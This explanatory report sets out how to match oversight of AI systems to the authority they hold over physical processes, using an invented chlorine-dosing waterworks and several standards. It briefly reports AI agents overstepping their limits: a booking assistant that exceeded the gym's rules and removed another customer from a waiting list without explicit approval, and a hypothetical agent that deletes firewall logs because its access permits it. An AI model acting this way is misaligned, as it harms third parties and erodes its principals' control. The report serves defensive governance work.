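# Matching the governance of an AI system to the authority it is given over a physical process

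## How AI is connected to a physical process, and what authority means

Waterworks, power grids, refineries and factories run on computers that measure a physical process and act on it. Engineers call these computers, together with their networks and field devices, operational technology (OT). Statistical models have helped run such plants for many years. Operators have now begun to connect newer kinds of artificial intelligence (AI): machine-learning models that predict faults or tune the process, and large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots). The LLMs sometimes work as agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

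AI systems connected to physical processes do very different jobs. One predicts when a pump will need a new bearing, and its mistakes lead to unnecessary repairs. Another sets the chlorine dose in a town's drinking water. Plant owners have to decide how much oversight each system needs, including who checks its output, what limits it works within, and how much testing it gets before it starts. That depends largely on the system's authority, meaning what it has both permission and the technical means to change in the physical process. Authority differs from capability, which is how well the system does its task. A system can also have permission without the means, or the means without permission, as when a written rule restricts an AI to reading data but its login also lets it write data.

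### The control loop

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automatic control as a loop. A sensor measures some property of the process, such as temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator (a valve, pump, switch or motor) carries out the command, which changes the process. The sensor then takes its next reading and the loop repeats, as it does in a room thermostat.

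In closed-loop control, measurements lead to actions without a person approving each one. Often no person could, because loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. NIST contrasts closed loops with open loops, where the equipment follows established settings, and with manual mode, where people control the system completely. NIST's 2023 text is the current final version, and a draft successor, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), adds an introduction to water and wastewater systems.

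Operators watch the process on a screen, the human-machine interface, where they can also change setpoints and adjust the controllers. In larger plants, a supervisory controller collects data from many local controllers and sends each of them a setpoint, and the local controllers operate the valves and pumps. This hierarchy is much older than the current wave of AI, and an AI system can attach to it beside the operator, in the supervisory layer, or at the equipment.

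Hazardous plants such as refineries and chemical works typically have a safety instrumented system in addition to the ordinary controls. Its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it acts when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure there cannot disable it. That independence lets it work even if the control system and the AI are both wrong. However, NIST notes that some modern designs let the safety system communicate with the control system. In those plants, engineers have to check that the safety system is still independent.

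### An invented waterworks

This report uses an invented waterworks as its running example. Water flows at 1,000 cubic metres an hour through a contact tank that holds 500 cubic metres, so it stays in the tank for 30 minutes. A pump adds chlorine at the tank's inlet, and a sensor at the same place measures the chlorine concentration. For simplicity, the example assumes that chlorine does not decay in the tank and that water leaves in the order it came in, although real tanks have some decay and mixing.

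Chlorine needs time to kill microbes, and a weaker dose needs longer, so engineers multiply the concentration by the minutes of contact. The invented plant must reach at least 15:

concentration (mg/L) × time (minutes) ≥ 15

At the normal concentration of 1.0 mg/L, the product is 1.0 × 30 = 30, twice the requirement. The lowest concentration that still disinfects is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 mg/L, and the upper limit for chlorine in the water is 4 mg/L, so any steady concentration in that range is acceptable. The control loop normally holds it at 1.0 mg/L. A sensor measures the concentration at the inlet, and the controller compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts the pump's speed.

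### Where the AI sits: the Purdue levels

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts its devices and networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance on AI in OT with the FBI, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They used the model to list established and potential uses of AI. The table gives one use from their list for each level, beside the matching part of the invented waterworks.

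| Purdue level | What belongs there | In the waterworks | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | The devices supply data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Controllers that automate one process or line | The chlorine controller | A small pre-trained model in the controller detects anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the systems behind them | The operator's screen | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
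| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant-wide systems, including the historian, a store of past measurements | The record of doses and flows | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate systems | Purchasing and planning | AI agents and LLMs improve business processes |

Most of these uses inform people and leave the action to them. Level 1 is the main exception, because CISA and ASD's ACSC also include models there that balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. They write that predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

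Researchers have already used LLMs to control physical equipment. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on LLM agents that respond to plant faults, reviews several experiments. In one from 2023, an LLM ran a building's heating and cooling. At each step it received the control objective, some worked examples and the current sensor readings, and it answered with an action such as a new thermostat or fan setting. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) built a group of LLM agents that read sensors and adjusted actuators in real time to regulate an industrial temperature. In another design, an LLM reads events from a whole production line as text and issues coordinated control or scheduling actions. These are research systems, so they don't show what ordinary plants have installed. But they do mean that an owner can no longer assume a language model is limited to office work.

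The Purdue level describes where an AI sits and therefore which connections it has. Placement matters because an AI needs some connection to affect the process, but the level alone doesn't determine its authority. A model inside a level 1 controller may only raise a flag, while a planning program on the business network may send production targets directly to the plant's setpoints without anyone reviewing them first.

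### Advisory, supervisory and direct control

A more useful division starts from what happens to the AI's output.

An advisory system affects the process only if a person acts on its output. In the advice variant of the waterworks, the AI suggests a chlorine setpoint each hour and an operator enters it.

In supervisory control, the AI changes setpoints and conventional controllers carry them out. In the setpoint variant, for example, the AI writes a setpoint to the chlorine controller, which accepts only values between 0.8 and 1.5 mg/L.

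In direct control, the AI itself commands the equipment. In the pump variant, it drives the dosing pump, which can deliver any dose from 0 to 10 mg/L.

Suppose the AI makes the same mistake in each variant, computing 0.3 mg/L when the correct value is 1.0 mg/L. Water at 0.3 mg/L gives a product of only 0.3 × 30 = 9, well short of 15.

In the advice variant, the number appears on a screen. An operator who knows that the plant normally runs at 1.0 will probably query it, in which case the water is unaffected. An operator who is busy, or who has entered two hundred sensible suggestions in a row, may type it in. The controller then slows the pump until the sensor reads 0.3. The controller detects no fault, because the measurement matches the target. Thirty minutes later, the first poorly disinfected water leaves the tank. By the next hourly suggestion, 1,000 cubic metres have received the wrong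 dose and half of that has left the tank.

In the setpoint variant, no person checks the number, but the controller rejects 0.3 because it is outside the accepted range, and dosing continues at the old setpoint. The AI can still choose a wrong setpoint within the range, but the product is 24 at 0.8 mg/L and 45 at 1.5 mg/L, and both are acceptable. As long as the sensor reads correctly and the controller works, no setpoint in that range will break either limit.

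In the pump variant, the pump starts dosing 0.3 mg/L, with no operator to question the figure and no controller to hold the concentration at a separate target. Someone may notice the low reading at the inlet and would have half an hour before the affected water leaves the tank. An error in the other direction could raise the dose to 10 mg/L, two and a half times the upper limit.

| Variant | Path from the AI's output to the water | Concentrations the AI can cause without a person | Concentration × minutes |
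|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Screen, operator, controller, pump | None | No change |
| Setpoint | Range check, controller, pump | 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L | 24 to 45 |
| Pump | Pump | 0 to 10 mg/L | 0 to 300 |

The path gets shorter from row to row, leaving fewer chances to stop the error. The AI's reach, meaning the range of conditions it can bring about, does not follow quite the same order. In the invented plant, operators can enter any value, so a careless operator can pass on a 0.3 from the AI that the controller would have refused if the AI had sent it directly. A short path with tight limits can therefore be safer than a long one that relies on someone paying attention.

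*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a supervisory LLM agent that responds to a fault by changing a few setpoints while conventional controllers keep running the loops. A setpoint can be a valid number but unreachable, such as a temperature target when the plant has no cooling capacity left. A simple range check would not catch this, so limits on setpoints take some engineering. The tutorial also covers agents that choose between operating modes or routes, for example by switching to another production sequence. Such an agent may never change a numerical target, but it still has supervisory authority in practice. In most plants, recovering from a fault involves both kinds of change.

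Other uses of AI have harmless-sounding names but need a closer look. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) sorts current uses into perception and estimation, control, and engineering support such as writing and checking control programs. Estimation is not advisory if a controller reads the AI's estimate as though it came from a sensor, because the output then reaches the process with no person in between. Drafting a control program is advisory because an engineer loads the program, but a mistake the engineer misses may then run for years. The paper also observes that AI in today's control systems mostly works within boundaries that the underlying control system sets. The setpoint variant, with its fixed range, is a small example.

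CISA and ASD's ACSC use a coarser division, between "passive" and "active" AI. They suggest feeding passive AI's recommendations into the plant's existing process for approving changes. They urge caution with active AI, which directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. Both the setpoint variant and the pump variant are active, but only the pump variant can make the water unsafe by itself, which is a good reason to distinguish supervisory from direct control.

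### The case for starting from authority

The idea of grading machines by how much they do without a person comes from research on remote control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate unmanned undersea vehicles with varying automation and proposed ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts on its own and ignores the human. "Supervisory control" had a different meaning in that work, where the supervisor was a person who monitored a partly autonomous machine and stepped in from time to time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A plant could automate the analysis heavily and the action hardly at all. They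 also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Later researchers have criticised such levels, but most current schemes for overseeing AI still use the basic idea.

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, makes the argument most bluntly for industrial plants in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*: "Capability does not create risk. Authority does." He argues that an AI that understands how a reactor works is not necessarily dangerous, but one that can influence the reactor may be. An unsafe answer from a chatbot does not by itself heat a vessel. Once an AI has authority over the process, the question is whether it can create an unsafe physical condition, which depends only partly on the quality of its answers.

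He asks what the AI can change, under which conditions it can do so, how close it is to the control function, and how directly its decisions lead to physical consequences. In the setpoint variant of the waterworks, the AI can set a target between 0.8 and 1.5 mg/L at any time, and one controller sits between it and the pump. In the pump variant, it can set the dose itself anywhere from 0 to 10 mg/L at any time, with no controller in between. An engineer can find all of this in the plant's configuration before the AI starts running.

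The slogan goes too far. Koelemij's own text is more careful and also says that risk emerges when capability and authority combine. A poor model makes more mistakes than a good one, so capability affects how often something goes wrong. Authority limits how bad each mistake can be. Those limits are the better place to start, because owners can inspect and change them, while a model's error rate in rare plant conditions is very hard to measure in advance. This argument rests on engineering practice, and Koelemij offers no accident statistics for it. It doesn't depend heavily on them, because the pump in the third variant can deliver 10 mg/L however accurate the model is.

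*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents in general. It ties the autonomy an organisation grants an agent to the accountability the organisation is willing to assume, and gives weight to whether people can undo the result. People can reverse a change that a coding agent commits to a software repository, but they cannot reverse commands sent to a chemical process or recall water that has left the contact tank.

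Koelemij places authority on a spectrum, from planning and recommendations, through coordination of process units, to changes in setpoints and operating sequences. He considers setpoint changes close to direct control. He is right about plants whose controllers accept any setpoint, because those controllers add very little protection. The setpoint variant would carry much the same risk as the pump variant if its controller did not limit setpoints to an accepted range.

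He also sees risk in AI that only advises. He says most industrial AI is still of this kind, but its recommendations can shape how operators read alarms, which repairs they put first and where they think the plant's limits are. He describes a slower danger too, in which a faulty or compromised system makes a series of small changes that each look plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. A person who approves the changes one at a time may miss the pattern. A fixed range on the setpoint would stop the changes from moving it past a set limit.

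His firmest conclusion is that an AI may optimise a process but must never also protect it, and that it should have no ability to alter shutdown logic, change the thresholds that trigger a shutdown, or bypass a safeguard. He follows process safety engineers, who assume that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong and build protection that works anyway. In the pump variant, a separate device that cuts off the chlorine before the water reaches 4 mg/L would prevent the worst overdose without any change to the AI. It would not help with the 0.3 underdose, which stopping the pump would make worse. That error needs a different safeguard, which stops the water.

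## Recording what the AI can change

An authority record lists everything an AI system can change in a plant, with one entry for each of its outputs. Engineers should write it before anyone picks a level of oversight, since otherwise the owner is choosing oversight for a system nobody has described. An output is anything from the AI that a person or machine might act on, such as a setpoint, a pump command, a maintenance date or a ranked list of alarms. Each entry gives:

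- the physical variable that the output affects, such as the chlorine concentration in the contact tank
- the range of values the AI may choose
- how fast it may move from one value to another
- the operating modes in which it may act, such as normal running, start-up or cleaning
- the person or device that carries the output out
- how long a wrong value takes to cause harm

How fast the AI can change a setting matters as well as the range it can change it over. In the pump variant of the waterworks, the AI can drop the dose from 1.0 to 0.3 mg/L in one step. If the plant capped changes at 0.1 mg/L per hour, a mistaken drop of that size would take seven hours, and an operator would have a fair chance of spotting it.

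Operating modes are easy to leave out of the record. Koelemij points out that a decision can be right in principle and still be unsafe because the AI based it on stale data, or because the plant was not in the expected mode. A 2023 incident at BHP's Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia shows how this happens. Autonomous trucks lost contact with their central systems, and an excavator operator lowered his bucket to the ground and left the cab. The link returned as he was going back, and a truck started moving again, reversed towards the excavator and hit it. Nobody was hurt. Steve Yates recounts the case in *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), a magazine article from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), and asks what authority governed the truck's return to autonomous operation. A record that listed only "running" and "stopped" would not be enough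 to answer that question, so it also has to cover the changes between modes, especially what the AI may do just after a restart or a restored connection.

### What the AI may do and what it could do

Those entries describe what the owner permits the AI to do. The record also needs to include what the AI's accounts and network connections let it do, which may be quite different.

In August, ASD's ACSC (2026) pointed to a small incident that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant made changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and the software did not block the bookings. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

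*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies, traces excess access to misconfiguration, entitlements broader than the task, and roles that an agent inherits by accident. It gives the hypothetical case of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its access allows it to, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

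Something similar could happen in the setpoint variant if an installer who was short of time gave the AI an engineer's login. The AI's instructions would still limit it to setpoints between 0.8 and 1.5 mg/L, but the login would also let it edit the controller's accepted range. It could then set any dose the pump can deliver, from 0 to 10 mg/L. The owner should choose oversight for this wider range, since the written limit won't stop a software fault or an intruder. Removing the extra access often costs less.

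To find the technical reach, an engineer can start by listing every login and key the AI uses, then checking the controller's configuration to see which values each one can write. Firewall rules and access lists then show which devices the AI's computer can reach. Both checks are necessary because some older industrial protocols, such as standard Modbus, do not verify who sent a command. On a network that uses them, a machine that can reach the controller may be able to write to it even if its account does not permit this.

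The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners explain how to collect this evidence in *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* (2025). They suggest using a tool that listens to network traffic, known as passive monitoring, and comparing the results with the plant's documents. Where the two differ, staff have to find out whether anyone planned the change. Active scanning can find more devices, but it can also freeze or crash old ones, so the plant has to test it first. The NCSC recommends giving priority to third-party connections that can change settings or control the process, which may well include an AI vendor's remote link.

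The most convincing check is for an engineer to log in as the AI on a spare controller or a simulator, try to write a setpoint of 0.3 mg/L, and then try to widen the accepted range. Both attempts should fail.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so engineers can later tell its changes from an operator's. They also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data to the AI and gives it no standing access to the plant. If the advice variant works that way, the AI can't write to the controller even if someone later misconfigures its account.

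Many organisations would first have to list their devices, because an owner without such a list will struggle to say which devices an AI can reach. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a Ponemon Institute survey of 620 IT and cybersecurity practitioners, of whom only 42% said their organisation had an asset inventory programme. The figure may not represent industrial plants well.

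### Indirect routes

An AI can also affect the process without sending it a setpoint or a command. Koelemij mentions alarm priorities, maintenance timing, production targets and the operator's understanding of the plant. Control code and vendors' built-in features belong on the list too. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Route | What could go wrong in the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | An AI ranks a low-chlorine alarm below a batch of minor ones, and the operator reaches it after the water has left the tank |
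| Maintenance timing | An AI postpones the cleaning of the chlorine sensor, which starts to read too high, so the controller doses too little |
| Production targets | A planning program raises the flow, so water spends less time in the tank |
| What operators see | An AI's summary of the last shift leaves out a dip in the chlorine concentration |
| Control code | An AI drafts the controller's range check with a lower limit of 0.08 instead of 0.8 mg/L, and the engineer misses it |
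| Vendor features | A replacement pump arrives with a self-tuning function that nobody asked for |

The planning program does not control the chlorine, but its production target affects disinfection because a higher flow shortens the contact time. If the program doubles the usual 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the contact time falls from 30 minutes to 15. The normal 1.0 mg/L then gives a product of 1.0 × 15 = 15, which only just meets the requirement, and 0.8 mg/L gives 12, which does not. At 0.8 mg/L, the water needs 15 ÷ 0.8 = 18.75 minutes of contact, which limits the flow to 1,600 cubic metres an hour. The setpoint variant's range is therefore safe only up to that flow, which an engineer who looked at the chlorine AI alone would not discover.

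AI features built in by vendors are harder to spot because the plant may never have decided to use AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. They expect more devices with AI that can modify control. They advise owners to use contracts to require details of the AI features and where the models run. Owners should also ask whether the device works without a constant connection to the vendor, and should keep the ability to turn the AI features off.

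The same agencies warn about false alarms from AI, which distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

### Drawing who controls what

A list of typical routes helps, but every plant also has its own, which a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find. Its users treat accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false signal. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. According to the handbook, the software therefore registered a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

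The analysis has four steps. In the first, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* uses the example of a chemical reactor, where one loss is people dying of toxic exposure and the matching hazard is a release of the toxic chemical. For the waterworks, the loss is people falling ill from drinking the water, and the hazards are water leaving the tank with a product below 15 or with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine. A pump failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and starting from causes makes it easy to miss others.

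Next, the team draws the control structure. Each box is a controller or a process, with commands on the downward arrows and feedback on the upward ones. A box higher up has authority over those below it. The controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or LLM agents, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes, and one box can be both controller and controlled. In the setpoint variant, the AI commands the chlorine controller while the operator can switch the AI off. Written as a table, with the planning program included, the diagram looks like this:

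| Controller | Command | Receiver | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning program | Flow target | Inflow pumps | Volume of water produced |
| Operator | Setpoint; AI on or off | Chlorine controller; AI | Readings and alarms on the screen |
| AI | Setpoint | Chlorine controller | Chlorine concentration at the inlet |
| Chlorine controller | Pump speed | Dosing pump | Chlorine concentration at the inlet |

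The table already shows two problems. The planning program changes the contact time but gets no feedback about disinfection, and the AI that could compensate gets no reading of the flow. The operator and the AI can also send the chlorine controller different setpoints, and the table doesn't specify which one takes precedence. Leveson and Thomas list missing feedback and conflicting commands among the flaws that a drawing alone can reveal.

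The feedback arrows need as much attention as the commands. An AI that ranks alarms or summarises a shift issues no commands, but it determines what the operator notices. For each feedback arrow, the team should ask whether any software filters, ranks, estimates or summarises the information it carries. For each box, the team should ask who wrote the program inside, who schedules the maintenance, and whether the vendor has added AI. The diagram shows functions, not physical devices, so the team can't use it to answer the questions about the boxes. For those, it can use the inventory that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend, which covers AI components and whatever relies on them.

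In the third step, the team looks for ways each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four: the controller doesn't send it, sends it when it causes a hazard, sends it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Sending too much or too little falls under the second. In the pump variant, the AI might fail to dose while water is flowing in, dose at 10 mg/L, react ten minutes late to a fall in concentration, or stop before the inflow stops. The team must also write down the circumstances in the record's column for operating modes, because a zero dose is correct when no water is flowing but dangerous when it is.

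Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe command, such as a faulty reading or an error in the AI's model of the tank. It also has to consider correct commands that are not carried out properly, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses in applying the method to AI. For example, the AI may command 1.0 mg/L while a blockage in the dosing line keeps the chlorine out of the water. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, adds a fifth step in which the findings are turned into safety requirements. One requirement for the waterworks might be that the setpoint AI may act only while the flow is at or below 1,600 cubic metres an hour.

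The handbook reports that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that those methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson and Thomas developed the method, so their claim calls for some caution, and a longer list of scenarios doesn't by itself prove that a plant will have fewer accidents. There is also less experience of using STPA on AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers only a simple control loop and leaves out systems with several AI agents or with hybrid human-AI controllers. The method is therefore less well tested for a plant where several agents adjust the same process.

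A full analysis takes time, and not every AI system warrants one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) asked participants only to map the system, because the method was complex, and used the results for a full analysis later. A plant could similarly have operators and engineers, who know how it really runs, draw the diagram, and have a safety specialist analyze the risky parts in more depth.

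### The record for the waterworks

STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst keeps an unsafe command in the analysis even if a safeguard will probably catch it. In the advice variant, an operator might or might not reject a bad suggestion, so the record gives both what the AI can change alone and what it can change through the operator. The figures below assume the normal flow, a correct sensor and a working controller.

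| Entry | Advice | Setpoint | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Suggested setpoint | Setpoint | Pump command |
| Variable affected | Chlorine concentration | Chlorine concentration | Chlorine concentration |
| Permitted range | Any suggestion | 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L | 0 to 10 mg/L |
| Technically possible range | None alone; 0 to 10 mg/L if the operator enters it | 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L, if the AI's login cannot edit the range | 0 to 10 mg/L |
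| Speed of change | One suggestion an hour, any size | Whole range in one step | Whole range in one step |
| Operating modes | All | All | All |
| Carried out by | Operator, controller, pump | Controller, pump | Pump |
| Time from wrong value to harm | 30 minutes after the operator enters it | No harm within the range | 30 minutes |
| Lowest concentration × minutes | 0, through the operator | 24 | 0 |
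| Highest concentration | 10 mg/L, through the operator | 1.5 mg/L | 10 mg/L |

The setpoint AI keeps the water safe even at its worst, when the product is 0.8 × 30 = 24. The pump AI can stop disinfection or dose at 10 mg/L. The advice AI can reach the same extremes, but only if an operator enters a value that should look absurd. The record should still include these figures for the advice AI, because how far the owner can rely on the operator is a separate question.

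An entry of "All" in the row for operating modes should concern the reader. It means that nobody has decided whether the AI may act during start-up or while a technician has removed the sensor for cleaning. Entries made only to fill a space on the form are a common sign that the record is unfinished.

Engineers may find other signs when they compare the record with the plant. The AI's account may have write access that nobody can explain. The log may show setpoint changes under a login that the AI shares with the operators, so no one can tell whether the AI or an operator made them. The vendor's device may be sending traffic to an undocumented address. For agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that staff keep a registry and regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and that agents be barred from changing their own privileges.

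If nobody can explain why the AI has certain access, the owner should count that access as part of the AI's authority until someone shows otherwise. In its January guidance on OT connections, ASD's ACSC (2026) says the business case for a connection should include why the plant needs it, what a compromise could do, and which senior person owns the risk. If nobody can provide this information for the AI's write access, engineers should check that nothing else in the plant depends on that access, then remove it at the next maintenance window.

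## Choosing a level of oversight from the published scales

The finished authority record shows what the AI can change and how quickly a wrong value would do harm. The owner then decides how much checking, testing and protection that authority calls for. Safety engineers and regulators have published several scales that can help, but the scales measure different things, so two careful engineers who pick different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same plant.

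Most of the scales factor in how bad the harm could be. For the waterworks, we assume that long underdosing could kill someone, since poorly disinfected water may carry dangerous microbes to a whole town.

### Control and severity: MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is a standard for finding and reducing hazards in military systems. Engineers who follow it rate most hazards by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. But the department considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine and rules out estimating it from historical data. For software, engineers therefore combine severity with how much control the software has over hardware. This method suits AI in a plant for the same reason that authority is a better starting point for governance than capability.

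Smith's (2012) conference presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, breaks the method into steps. The team starts with a hazard it has already identified and decides how much control the software has over it. That level of control and the hazard's severity together give a "criticality index" from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding. The index sets the "level of rigor", the analysis and testing the software has to go through. The team then uses the results to reassess the hazard.

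There are four severity categories. An accident is Catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million, and long underdosing falls in this category. An accident is Critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents could make someone miss a day or more of work or cost at least $100,000, and Negligible ones are less severe. Environmental damage also counts towards severity.

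The table gives the five categories of control, with the criticality index for each severity.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | Controls hardware that matters to safety, with no planned way to detect an error and step in before harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent harm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
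| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller has to complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions; several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: Influential | Supplies safety-related information to operators, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

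Each index requires a minimum amount of work. A team that does not finish the work must record the risk in the right-hand column. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or formally accept the risk.

| Index | Required work | Risk if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
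| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no bearing on safety | Not applicable |

The pump variant of the waterworks falls into category 1, which gives it index 1. Someone might notice the low reading within half an hour, but nobody has planned how to detect the error or what to do about it, and category 2 requires both.

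The setpoint variant falls into category 2 because the controller's range check can stop an unsafe value before it reaches the pump. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and the range check is only one. At the highest severity, category 2 also gives index 1.

So the two variants get the same index, although the pump AI can stop disinfection and the setpoint AI can't make the water unsafe at normal flow. The matrix separates categories 1 and 2 only in the Critical column, so if the worst outcome were three people in hospital, the setpoint variant would have index 2 and the pump variant would still have index 1.

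The method bases severity on the hazard and counts safeguards through the control category, so the setpoint AI doesn't get a lower severity even if its range limit prevents a fatal underdose. This is partly reasonable, because the range check could fail or the flow could rise above the level at which the range is safe. But the method gives the owner very little credit for a well-chosen limit.

The advice variant is harder to place. If the operator ignores the AI, dosing continues at 1.0 mg/L, so nobody has to act on its output to avoid an accident. This suggests category 4 and index 3. However, category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible harm. Information about a potentially fatal hazard is "safety-critical", a term used in category 3, which would give index 2. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial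 Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper for the US Navy, takes the stricter view that software supplying safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard can be placed no safer than category 3. The matrix seems to support the looser reading, because it has an index for category 4 in the Catastrophic column, which would be pointless under the stricter one. A cautious owner could do the work for index 2 anyway.

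A more basic problem is that index 1 requires code analysis, which Nagy and Sivapragasam judged would likely be impossible for a machine-learning function. A reviewer can follow ordinary code line by line, but a trained model's behaviour comes from numbers learned from data. Testing every possible input would take too long even for small systems. Index 2 may not be straightforward either. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what it would mean to analyse the architecture or design of a neural network that its own developer only partly understands. Their main recommendation is to give the AI less control, with category 3 as the goal.

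In the setpoint variant, the owner could follow that recommendation by adding a second chlorine sensor and a valve that closes the tank's outlet, both independent of the AI and the controller. If there were enough such safeguards to cover both underdosing and overdosing, the AI would move to category 3 and index 2. The range check would still need its own thorough analysis, but it is only a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer can read.

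The Department of Defense also ranks ways to reduce a risk. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by other design changes, engineered safeguards and warning devices. Procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone where the harm could be Catastrophic or Critical. Under this ranking, telling operators to check each suggestion is a weak safeguard if it is the only one in the advice variant.

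The definitions and tables above are from the 2012 text. The current edition is the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which incorporates a first set of changes. In a Pentagon presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) connect those changes to a plan for reducing civilian harm. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a revision might follow. Military organisations may adapt the matrix with formal approval. For example, one Air Force test complex has its own version with categories A to E. A waterworks does not have to use the standard and could adapt it more freely.

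### The AI's part in a safety function: ISO/IEC TR 5469

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical edition. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there to protect against a specific hazardous event.

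The report includes an example classification scheme with two axes. One is the usage level, which depends on how the AI relates to the safety function.

| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Inside a safety-relevant system, but without automated decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Only in the development of such a system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
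| B2 | Only in the development of such a system, where the resulting function makes no automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The other axis is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula with values chosen by hand would usually be in Class I. For Class II technology, the existing standards leave gaps that engineers can fill with additional methods of design and testing. Technology is in Class III if additional methods cannot fill those gaps. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, even though the software libraries they run on may be in Class I.

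At levels A1 to C, engineers can apply existing standards to Class I and a suitable combination of existing and additional requirements to Class II. For Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of methods when they published the report. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, because the AI can't affect the safety function. The scheme allows an AI to keep learning in service only at level D.

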